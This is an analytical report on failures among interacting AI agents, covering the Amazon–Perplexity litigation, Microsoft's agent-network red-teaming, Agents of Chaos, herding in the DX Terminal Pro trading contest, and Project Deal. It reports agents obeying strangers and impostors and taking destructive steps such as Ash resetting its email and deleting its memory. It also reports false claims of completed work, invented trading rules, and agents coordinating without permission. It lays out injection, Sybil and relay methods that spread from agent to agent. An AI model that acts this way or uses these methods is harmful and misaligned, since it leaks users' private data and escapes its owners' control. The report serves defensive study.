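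On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and is the only part of the system that contacts Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions such as where to go next on the page. The court concluded that the customer, with the assistant's help, was the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity was unlikely to have broken the federal anti-hacking law or its Californian counterpart. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

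The decision does not give every shopping agent a right to access every online store. Courts could treat an agent differently if it runs on its company's servers and contacts Amazon directly, and the court left open whether Amazon could sue on other grounds. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon, leaving the August ruling in place.

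*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter if the claim concerns which computers contacted Amazon, since the August ruling depended on that point. After the filing, the lawsuit was still open and no court order was in force against Comet. The OECD monitor entry *US Court Blocks Perplexity AI's Shopping Bots on Amazon* describes only the March order and is out of date.

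On 20 September Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse, without a court order, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored passwords without seeing them.

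No customer is known to have lost an Amazon account over either dispute. The March order was directed at Perplexity, and the block on Muse stopped the agent but still let customers shop for themselves. Unlike in the other lockouts, the agents were doing what their users wanted. Amazon's objection would apply even to a single agent shopping in an otherwise human market, so the conflict did not depend on agents responding to one another.

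## Messages that spread from agent to agent

Researchers who downloaded Moltbook's posts couldn't see whether other agents obeyed them, but in two tests from early 2026, other researchers could follow both sides of the exchange. People set out to cause trouble in both tests, so the results show what can go wrong but give little idea of how often it would happen unprovoked.

The larger test, described in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), took place on an internal Microsoft platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on one of several GPT models, and a timer woke it every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, send direct messages, pay one another from a wallet and trade in a marketplace. Other agents' votes determined an agent's reputation score, and a low score cut off some of its tools. The agents had been running for weeks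 by the time of the tests. One company could inspect and stop every agent, so this was not an open market.

### A message that six agents passed on

The attacker sent one agent a message, presented as a game, with instructions to look up private data about its user's wallet, send the data back and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. Without further action by the attacker, all six agents in the test group complied, and the message then returned to the agent that had received it first. It kept circulating for more than 12 minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their limits on actions. By then it had caused over 100 model calls, which the agents' users had to pay for.

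The first agent's leak was a single-agent failure, since it obeyed a stranger. The other five leaks and the endless circulation were interaction failures, because fixed scripts in place of the other agents would not have forwarded anything. The attacker could perhaps have obtained the same data by writing to all six agents directly, so forwarding mainly saved effort and increased the bill. Microsoft Research does not report that any money left a wallet.

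### An accusation with 299 comments

In another test, the attacker got one agent to post a false claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some of the others invented supporting details, for instance that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

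Votes and comments made the post more visible, which brought in more agents. Some of them added votes and made-up evidence of their own, so later readers saw what looked like several independent witnesses. This was an interaction failure, because agents with posts fixed in advance would not have joined in. The accused agent could also have lost some of its tools through a lower reputation score, although Microsoft Research doesn't report that this happened.

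It is less clear how far the accusation spread by itself. Microsoft Research does not say exactly how many agents the attacker nudged, or compare the thread with one in which no agents were nudged. The agent with 108 comments wrote more than a third of the discussion, so the comment total overstates how many agents took part.

### Auditors who vouched for one another

The attacker next registered three Sybil accounts, like those behind the fabricated ratings, and gave them official-sounding names. Each account contacted the same agent about an invented audit and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it, so if the agent checked with them, it would be asking the attacker again.

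Many agents complied. One named five agents with which it had exchanged private messages and summarised each conversation. Another added the attacker's text to its system prompt, the instructions its model receives at every step, so the attacker could influence its later actions too. Some agents refused, including one that replied that "a chorus is not a credential". The attacker meant the messages to look unrelated, but in one case all three arrived within eight seconds, which should have been a warning.

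Under the replacement test, this is a single-agent failure, because one attacker had planned all three roles and three scripts with prepared answers could have played them. The agent mistakenly accepted references supplied by the person making the claim, as people also do. Microsoft Research presents this as a risk that appears only when agents interact.

A fourth test did depend on an intermediary agent. The attacker told this agent that its job was to help another agent settle in and report back on how that agent was set up. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which did not mention the attacker. Over five messages, the target disclosed its user's medical schedule, disability accommodation, pharmacy and emergency contact, and the intermediary passed them on.

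A fixed script would not have accepted this request, so this route to the attacker depended on agents interacting. The target's willingness to share medical details with another agent was a weakness in the target itself, and it might have told the attacker directly if asked. Such a request is also hard to block because the go-between rewrites it. A filter that looked for the attacker's original wording would have missed the questionnaire.

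### Warnings that spread the same way

A few agents began warning others about suspicious messages without being instructed to. One of these agents had only a general instruction to protect its user's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post in the forum. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

The shared wording suggests that these agents had read the post, and that votes can spread caution as well as accusations. It is not strong evidence of how much the warnings helped, because Microsoft Research gives no refusal rates from before and after the post, and a model may grant a request one time and refuse it the next. The warnings were also a reaction to the attacks, so agents on a platform without attacks might not have produced them.

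### When a message keeps spreading

A message keeps spreading if each agent that passes it on gets, on average, at least one more agent to do the same. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. Each round of forwarding tends to involve more agents than the last when R is above one, but the rounds shrink and the message dies out when R is below one. If every agent that complies forwards the message to *k* others, and a share *p* of those comply in turn, then R = *kp*.

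If each agent that complies with a message forwards it to ten others, and one in five of them complies, then each compliant agent leads to two more (R = 2). The number of newly compliant agents doubles each round, so starting from one agent, the tenth round would add 1,024. On a platform with 100 agents, growth would stall long before that because most recipients would already have seen the message.

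*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that copy themselves between agents, states that any R above one guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. That holds for the averages in its model, but a real message can still die out early by chance. In the example with ten recipients, the chance that all ten refuse is 11%. Including later rounds, about 16% of messages would die out even in an unlimited population.

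A cap on forwarding lowers *k*. The table shows its effect when one in five recipients complies and when one in two does. When R is below one, an average of 1 / (1 − R) agents comply, including the first.

| Recipients allowed per agent | R if 1 in 5 comply | Average total | R if 1 in 2 comply | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Keeps growing | 5 | Keeps growing |
| 5 | 1 | Borderline | 2.5 | Keeps growing |
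| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 2 | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1 | Borderline |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2 |

A cap of four is enough to stop the less persuasive message but not the more persuasive one. The messaging service WhatsApp had a similar problem when it limited people to forwarding a message to five recipients at once. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) modeled the effect using data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that such limits could delay a message considerably but not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups. A group counts as one recipient, so five forwards to groups of 50 can reach 250 people. A cap on direct messages between agents would have the same weakness if agents could still post in a forum that every agent reads.

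Even a cap of one recipient per forward would not have stopped the message in Microsoft's test, because each of the six agents forwarded it to exactly one other and none refused. One copy therefore kept circulating even after it had reached all six. If each agent had had a 10% chance of refusing each time it received the message, the chain would have ended after an average of ten visits, counting the first.

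Microsoft Research proposes limiting both the rate of messages and the number of hops, or handovers from one agent to the next. With R at 2, a limit of three hops would hold the average total to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 agents. But a platform can count hops only if it recognises the message each time, which would have been difficult with the rewritten questionnaire. A rate limit doesn't lower R by itself, but it slows the spread and gives people time to step in.

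Warnings lower *p* instead. If half the agents in the example had read a warning and always refused, the share that complied would fall from one in five to one in ten, and R would fall from 2 to 1. Any further refusals would make the message die out. A warning can therefore protect even agents that never read it, because fewer agents pass the message on to them.

The share of agents that comply may be much higher than their ordinary behavior suggests. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested agents on 20 scenarios in four model set-ups. On normal tasks, the agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers gave them unfinished work in which another model had already started on a harmful course, the agents continued on that course in 40–95% of cases. This was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when the researchers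 asked for the harmful action directly.

These figures do not give a value of *p* for an open market, because Wu and colleagues inserted the harmful work into the agent's own context as a task already under way, which is likely to have more influence than a message from a stranger. They also state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining chain. Their results show that testing an agent by itself on ordinary tasks can miss how readily it continues someone else's mistake.

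Instructions may spread between agents that don't exchange messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants whose users shared documents. An assistant read a document with planted instructions, stored them in its memory and later copied them into a document that another assistant read. In the larger simulations, the instructions reached 60–80% of the assistants and travelled up to eight hops. The main version of the attack, however, relied on a server run by the attacker. Assistants sent their documents to the server, which inserted a clean copy of the instructions. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported a non-economic case from mid-2026 in which OpenAI's test agents coordinated without permission through a message board they had improvised.

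### Strangers' orders and agents' errors

The second test had fewer agents but much fuller records. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to try to break a group of OpenClaw agents over two weeks. The study names six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts and could talk to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. They did not trade in a market, and people prompted most of what they did.

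Many of the worst failures involved a single agent obeying a stranger. In the best-known case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, Ash suggested resetting its email account, and she approved twice. The reset disabled Ash's own email by removing the email software's settings from its machine. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the provider's server. Ash's owner had to set up the email again.

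That failure and several others were single-agent failures, because the other party was a person. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner and, in a new private channel, got Ash to delete its memory files.

Ash described its email reset on Moltbook, which led another account to put it on an "arrests" list and falsely accuse it of stealing the password. The password's owner had asked for the deletion. Shapira and colleagues report no further consequences. The post has since disappeared, and as with other Moltbook posts, a person may have written it.

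Shapira and colleagues also describe a planned test of whether agents would spread a false accusation against a person. A researcher posed as Ash's owner, invented an emergency and told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to post on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended. Within minutes, people who had received the email were asking about it. Here too, one agent obeyed an impostor, and no other agent is reported to have passed the accusation on.

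The clearest attempt to reach a second agent used a rules document that Ash had helped a stranger write. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the stranger could still edit it and later added special days with their own rules. Ash followed these rules and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the chat server after the stranger added a list of banned members.

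Ash then shared the link with another agent. Shapira and colleagues write that nobody had prompted it to, but also that other agents had asked about the document. They do not report that the second agent followed the rules or passed them on, or that any agent shut down because of Ash's messages. The case shows one successful takeover and a possible route to a second, but gives no evidence that R was above zero. In a separate test, an agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast hidden instructions to others.

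Sharing between agents also did some good. Doug, an agent that had learned to download research papers, taught another agent, Mira, to do the same. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had different software, so the two worked out an alternative. A researcher later sent both agents similar requests to move files. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed to stop granting them, but the study does not report a later test of whether it did.

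A second opinion from another agent was less useful when both relied on the same evidence. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both correctly rejected the claim and told each other so. But they checked it by messaging the Discord account, and a thief in control of it would also have said nothing was wrong. If the claim had been true, both agents would probably have kept obeying the thief. That would have been largely a common-cause failure, like the onion contract that Claudius and its supervisor both approved.

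### Conversations that don't end

Two agents can also waste money without spreading anything to a third. If each must answer the other's last message, the exchange continues until one reaches a limit or a person steps in. Claudius and its supervisor had overnight conversations of this kind in Anthropic's shop.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash and an agent called Flux seemed unable to stop replying to each other, so their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. After this false alarm, the researchers tried to produce a real loop. One of them, who owned neither agent, told both to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The conversation lasted at least nine days, during which the agents designed a system for coordinating their work.

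This was an interaction failure because each reply triggered the next, but a person had ordered the conversation. The agents used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* gives a price of $15 per million tokens for text produced by one Claude model. At that price, the nine-day conversation would have cost about 90 cents.

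Anhaia's title refers to a far more expensive loop, in which two agents supposedly ran up $47,000 in fees over 11 days by asking each other for clarification. Anhaia traces the story to an article on the blogging site Medium, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) retells it and attributes it to a company called GetOnStack. In this account, the company had four agents researching market data. One asked another for help, the second asked for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange.

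GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent this kind of failure. ZenML notes that the account also serves as a sales pitch and that nobody has independently verified the claims about the product. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed repost by Data Party THU, also ends with an argument for new infrastructure. None of these accounts includes an invoice or a log of the conversation.

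The figures also don't add up. The reported costs were $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, when the team stopped the agents. These total $25,658, so the loop would explain only a little over half the bill even if it had caused all of those costs. An 11-day loop that ended in the fourth week also could not have caused the sevenfold rise between the first week and the second. Other waste may have contributed, since ZenML's summary lists a separate fault in which agents reloaded whole sets of documentation for every request, at $1,350 a day.

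Later versions disagree about how the team found out. Anhaia writes that the team noticed only when the monthly invoice arrived, but according to RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, the team attributed the rising costs to user growth. Anhaia also notes that Tech Startups gave the four agents separate roles that do not appear in the Medium article. By 2026, the story was being credited to a new source. Mavrou's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep* attributes it to an investigation by the crypto company Edge & Node, whose chief executive she interviewed. These retellings repeat the same 11 days and $47,000, so they are not independent confirmation.

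Such a loop is plausible because *Agents of Chaos* describes one produced on request. The $47,000 figure is not reliable, so the story should not count as a documented loss of that size. If the loop did happen, it was an interaction failure, since a script that sent one prepared answer would have ended it. But it would not have been in an open market, because all four agents belonged to one company, which could have read the whole conversation at any time. If the two looping agents had belonged to different owners, each owner could have seen the messages but only its own share of the bill.

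## Herding and losses when thousands of agents trade in one market

Agents in a market can affect one another without exchanging messages, because each trade changes the price the others see. The fullest record of this with real money comes from DX Terminal Pro, a trading contest with 3,505 funded accounts that ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Agents crowded into the same tokens, at one point hundreds of them within a minute, and the typical account lost about half of its owner's stake. It is less clear whether the agents were reacting to one another or how much of the loss the crowding caused.

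DXRG, the company that ran the contest, also wrote both studies of it, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) and, five months later, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). DXRG builds the software around trading agents, so it has an interest in the papers' main conclusion, that this software matters more than the model. But the second paper also reports heavy losses and retracts three of the team's earlier findings, and anyone can check the contest's trades on the blockchain, though not the figures from the company's internal logs.

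### How the contest worked

Each owner put ETH into a vault, a program on the Base blockchain that let an agent trade the money but not withdraw it. The agents could trade 12 memecoins, joke tokens whose value depends almost entirely on attention. Each swap cost 2.3% of the amount traded. All the agents ran on the same version of Qwen3. Owners could write a strategy and set five sliders for preferences such as risk and trade size, but they could not choose trades themselves.

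DXRG's software prompted each running vault's agent about every five minutes. The prompt listed each token's price, recent price changes, trading volume and net flow (purchases minus sales), along with the vault's holdings and the owner's instructions. The agent then chose to buy, sell or wait. The agents could not message one another.

From the seventh day, the contest regularly eliminated the token with the lowest market value. According to DXRG's pre-launch press release (2026), the organisers used the eliminated token's funds to buy the leading token, and would continue until one token remained. Holders of an eliminated token received some of the leading token as compensation.

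DX Terminal Pro was only partly an open market. Anyone who owned one of DXRG's digital collectibles could enter, but DXRG ran every agent and outsiders could not trade. This gave the company a complete log but kept out traders who might have sold during a rush or bought after a crash.

### The rush into FEET

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 vaults active during the contest bought a token called FEET within one hour, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute. The software would have prompted only about 690 to 860 agents in an average minute even if all 3,454 vaults had been running, so more than half of the agents prompted in the busiest minute seem to have bought. The share would be lower if the software sent prompts or trades in batches.

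Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 sell cascades, which they define as at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. This threshold is low, at only 0.3% of all vaults. If half of the contest's roughly 300,000 on-chain actions were sales, spread evenly over 12 tokens and 21 days, each token would average about four sales every ten minutes. Independent sellers would then reach ten sales in about 1% of the ten-minute periods, or some 360 times. If the same sales were spread over only six tokens, chance alone would produce more than 5,000 such periods. The number of tokens fell during the contest, so the cascade count is weak evidence of herding, in which many traders take the same side of a trade within a short time.

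In the largest cascade, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales. At that pace, the cascade would have taken more than an hour. Over the whole contest, the software prompted about four agents a second, so around 40 agents would have had a turn in a typical gap, and only one of them sold.

The vaults' holdings also grew more alike. Barton and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens that two vaults both hold by the number that at least one of them holds. If one vault holds tokens A, B and C and another holds B, C and D, they share two of four tokens, so their index is 0.5. The average over all pairs rose from 0.304 to 0.473.

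Eliminating tokens would raise this average even if no agent imitated another. Two vaults that each hold four tokens picked at random from 12 have an average index of 0.22. If only eight tokens are left, it rises to 0.36. Paying compensation in the leading token would also have made holdings more alike. The rush into FEET is much harder to explain by either effect.

### How far the rush was from chance

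If each of *n* agents has a probability *p* of buying a token in a given hour, the variance of the number of buyers is:

Var = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the average correlation between two agents' decisions. Each agent contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agents contributes *rp*(1 − *p*). When the agents decide independently, *r* is zero and the pairs contribute nothing.

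If *n* = 3,454 and *p* = 0.02, the expected number of buyers is 69. This value of *p* is a high estimate, because if half of the 300,000 actions were purchases, the average chance of buying a particular token in a particular hour was below 1%. With *r* = 0, the standard deviation is about 8, so 1,544 buyers would be about 180 standard deviations above the average. That count was presumably the most extreme among the contest's roughly 6,000 combinations of token and hour, but independent agents would almost never have exceeded 110 buyers in any of them.

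With *r* = 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 108, so a correlation that would be hard to notice between any two agents makes the number of buyers 13 times as variable. Even then, 1,544 buyers is nearly 14 standard deviations above the average. This suggests the correlation was stronger, although correlated decisions also make extreme hourly counts more common than they would be under a bell curve.

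Adding more agents does not eliminate the problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for the average action of a group. Part of the variance in that average shrinks as the group grows, but the rest stays the same. In the example with *r* = 0.05, the share of agents that buy in an hour has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, however many agents there are.

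### One correlation, two possible causes

The correlation doesn't show why the agents acted together, because either a common cause or interaction between agents could produce it. Suppose that agents cannot see the effects of one another's trades. In nine hours out of ten, each has a 1% chance of buying. In the tenth hour, a shared data feed looks promising and the chance rises to 11%. The average chance is 2%, and this common cause alone gives an *r* of about 0.05. Interaction could produce the same *r* if the outside information never changed but each purchase raised the price and made the next agent more likely to buy.

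Economists struggled to identify herding among human investors long before LLM agents existed. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) distinguish spurious herding, in which investors respond alike to the same information, from intentional herding, in which they copy one another. They warn that it may be impossible to tell the two apart using trading data. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) similarly criticized studies for treating clustered trades as proof of herding.

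Copying can be sensible when other people have information of their own. In Bikhchandani and Sharma's simplest model, investors decide one after another. Each has a private signal about whether an investment is good and sees what earlier investors did. Once those who invested outnumber those who declined by two, everyone afterwards invests whatever their own signal. If each signal is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, hardly better than a single investor's 45% error rate.

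Agents in DX Terminal Pro had even less reason to learn from one another, because they used the same LLM and market data and differed mainly in their owners' instructions and their holdings. The simple model also assumes a fixed price, whereas each purchase of FEET made the next one more expensive. But a higher price could also attract agents that took a recent rise as a reason to buy. That would count as interaction even if no agent was trying to copy another.

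DXAP, DXRG's next trading system, provides some evidence for both causes. It ran from June 2026 and mostly used paper money at live market prices, so most trades could not move those prices. Each agent's prompt listed nine assets: the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three with the most trading. Barton and colleagues found that 46.5% of new positions were in these assets, compared with the 8.9% expected if agents had chosen at random. Agents chose the third-ranked gainer, which was on the list, an estimated 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not. A shared prompt can therefore concentrate trades without any feedback through prices.

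The DXAP agents also favoured assets that had just risen. They opened positions after a rise of more than 0.75% in an hour 2.46 times as often as they would have with random timing. This habit has little effect on prices in a large outside market, but in DX Terminal Pro the agents' own purchases would have produced the rises that attracted more agents. The comparison is only suggestive because most DXAP agents ran on a newer Qwen model, but a common cause and feedback probably both contributed to the rush into FEET. Barton and colleagues decline to single out one cause.

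### An experiment that could separate them

DXRG kept the prompt behind every decision, so it could test this by running something close to the replacement test on a real incident. It could take the prompts from the hour of the rush, reset FEET's price, volume and net flow to their values just before it, and rerun the model. If nearly as many agents still chose to buy, a common cause would be enough to explain the rush. If most stopped buying, the rush depended on feedback.

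Studies of trading agents seldom include replays of a decision with identical inputs. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked ten types of record by how often such studies include them, and these replays came last. DXRG would need such a replay as a baseline, because the model's choices vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same.

A replay tests one decision at a time, so it cannot show how many more purchases each one would have led to. To measure this, DXRG could run another contest with play money and randomly assign agents to two groups. One group would receive the normal data feed, and the other would receive prices and volumes calculated without the agents' recent trades. If the rush appeared only in the first group, feedback would be the cause. DXRG could also give half of each group a different model to measure how much of the rush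 depends on all the agents sharing one.

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, fixed in advance so that no model could affect what another saw. After they removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the remaining trading was still correlated across models. Combining more and more models would have cut the variance of this remaining trading only from 0.021 to 0.010. The correlation was higher between more capable models, although seven is a small sample.

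Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which trades did move the price. When the language models had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers next gave every model eight comments each round, all claiming the asset was worth 25–30% less than the displayed value. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Acting alike was harmful only when the shared information was wrong. Unlike a memecoin, the simulated asset had a true value, so accurate traders could bring the price back to it.

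### Who took the other side

The agents in DX Terminal Pro shared one model but did not always trade in the same direction. Barton and colleagues report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. They attribute this to differences in the owners' instructions, slider settings and existing holdings.

But the measure is easy to satisfy. If 99 agents buy a token and one sells it within five minutes, all 100 trades count as two-sided. Busy periods are the most likely to include at least one trade in each direction, so even a large rush in one direction would raise the figure. The difference between the number of buyers and sellers in each period would be a better measure of herding.

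Nearly all of DX Terminal Pro's agents could have bought at the same time, because they traded with automated pools, which sell to any number of buyers at a rising price. In most markets, every buyer needs a seller, so traders cannot all join a buying herd.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) proves that, in one type of market, a large enough trading fee removes the profit from trading ahead of a herd, but no fee makes it profitable to trade against one. That requires something from outside the market, such as traders who profit from a gap between its price and the price elsewhere. In a simulation with a smaller fee, the result depended on how many of the learning traders followed the herd at the start. When 15% did, nearly all of them learned to stop, but when 40% did, the share rose to 98%.

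Agents rushed into FEET even though DX Terminal Pro had a high fee and no outside traders. This fits the theory only loosely, because the theory assumes that traders learn what is profitable, while the contest's agents kept the same language model and prompt template throughout.

### Half the stake lost, 92% of the money withdrawn

Barton and colleagues report that the median vault ended with 0.492 times its stake and that 16.2% of vaults made a profit, yet owners withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ETH they had deposited, or 92%. These figures can all be true because a median counts every vault equally, while the withdrawal total gives more weight to large ones. Suppose nine owners deposit 1 ETH each and get back 0.49 each, while a tenth deposits 91 ETH and gets back 87.59. The median return is 0.49 times the stake, but together the owners have withdrawn 92 of their 100 ETH.

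Large vaults could have kept most of their value by trading little. According to DXRG's launch press release (2026), owners could withdraw their capital at any time, and the withdrawal total includes ETH that no agent spent. The papers do not define the return behind the 0.492 figure. If it covers only money that agents used for trading, an owner who deposited 10 ETH, had an agent trade 1 ETH and lose half of it, and withdrew the rest would have a return of 0.5 while recovering 95% of the deposit. Money that an owner withdrew and deposited again would also count twice in both totals.

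Large gains in some vaults may also explain part of the gap. If every owner had deposited the same amount and the losing vaults had returned 49% of deposits on average, the 16.2% that made a profit would have needed to return about 3.1 times their deposits to bring the total to 92%. Some memecoin traders make gains that large, but the papers don't include the distribution of returns.

Most owners lost money, many of them heavily, but the owners as a group recovered most of their ETH. The missing 8% is not an exact measure of their combined loss, because some ETH may have remained in vaults or trading pools when DXRG counted, and some owners still held the winning token.

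### What fees could explain

Fees can halve a balance even if prices never move. Each swap of the whole balance leaves 97.7% of it, so 30 swaps (15 purchases, each followed by a sale) leave 0.977³⁰, or 49.8%. This is close to the median vault's 49.2%, which might suggest that fees explain the losses.

But agents did not usually trade their whole balance. At the highest setting of the trade-size slider, they spent about 95% of their available ETH on a purchase, and 30 swaps of that size would cost 48% of the balance. At the lowest setting, they spent about 2%, and 30 swaps would cost 1.4%.

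Fees took a much smaller share of the money overall. Agents traded about $20 million, which at 2.3% comes to $460,000 in fees. According to DXRG's launch press release, owners had deposited more than $6.1 million by the second day, so fees were at most about 7.5% of deposits, and less if later deposits are included. An agent would have had to trade about 30 times its vault's balance to lose half of it to fees alone, whereas total trading was at most just over three times deposits. Some small, very active vaults may have lost that much to fees, but falling token prices probably cost most of the others more.

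Of 908 vaults that bought on launch day, 82 still held their tokens when DXRG checked. 89% of those were at a loss, and the average result for all 82 was −20.1%. The 826 vaults that had already sold may have done better or worse.

Under the replacement test, a loss to fees is a single-agent failure, because an agent pays the same fee whoever else is trading. A loss from buying late in a price rise and selling after the fall could be an interaction failure, if agents reacting to each other caused the rise. Neither paper separates the losses due to fees, herding and ordinary bad trades, so the median loss does not measure the cost of herding.

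### A rule that many agents misread

One failure in DXRG's pre-launch tests had a clearer cause, the agents' prompt. A token called DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated, and its price crashed. Holders were due compensation in the leading token, so keeping DOGPANTS could pay better than selling it. But the prompt mentioned the crash first, and agents treated it as a reason to sell. They placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, in tests that typically had about 2,000 agents.

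The agents made the same mistake mainly because they shared a model and a badly arranged prompt. Their sales may also have pushed the price down further and triggered more sales, but the original mistake did not depend on that. After DXRG rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation first, agents in the affected test group invested much more of their capital. Barton and colleagues do not report a new count of DOGPANTS sales, so the test supports their explanation but does not measure the effect on this particular error.

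In another shared error, agents in early tests justified 57% of their sales with rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A". The error continued in the live contest, where Barton and colleagues found invented rules or facts in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. These percentages don't measure how much money the errors lost, because a trade with a made-up justification may still have been profitable.

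### Bets that ignored risk

The DXAP agents traded perpetual futures on the Hyperliquid exchange. These contracts follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. Traders can use leverage, taking positions larger than the money they put up. With fivefold leverage, a 20% fall in the asset's price wipes out the stake. The exchange normally closes the position before then, which is called liquidation.

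A careful trader would use less leverage on assets whose prices move more. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving, and the median leverage was 5.0 in every group. In the calmest group, a typical hourly price move was 0.31%, which changed the value of the stake by about 1.5% at fivefold leverage. In the most volatile group, a typical move was 1.75%, which changed it by about 8.8%. The share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

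The owners' settings strongly influenced leverage, which rose with each step of the risk slider. When an owner wrote a figure into the strategy, the agent tended to follow it. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest setting for trading frequency held only about 11% of the positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations. Liquidations made up 74% of the gross losses.

Each of these losses was a single-agent failure, because an agent with too much leverage would have lost the same amount if no other DXAP agent had been in the market. The pattern across the fleet came from shared settings and software, and nearly all the active agents also ran on the same model. Herding is unlikely to have driven prices against them, since most of their trades were simulated.

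The fleet lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July, according to DXRG's recalculation, which applied the same fee rate to all the trades. Without fees, it would have lost $148,000, so poor trading accounted for about two-thirds of the total. Most of the accounts held simulated money, and the paper does not report real and simulated losses separately.

In the week to 15 August, 15% of DXAP agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human-scale retail accounts on Hyperliquid. DXRG took that sample from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. But the agents had advantages too, because their paper accounts traded at the quoted price however large the order, paid no regular charges for holding a position, and could lose roughly twice as much before liquidation as the real exchange would have allowed.

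## Agents bargaining with agents: real trades and simulated markets

Agents in DX Terminal Pro affected one another only through prices. In a market that Anthropic ran for its staff, agents haggled in words over real goods. Owners with weaker agents got worse prices, apparently without noticing. Most other evidence on bargaining between agents comes from simulations.

### Project Deal's four markets

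For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and made offers in a Slack channel, and the employees could not intervene or approve anything. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

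Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, an all-Opus one, and participants did not learn which it was until they had answered a survey about the results of all four.

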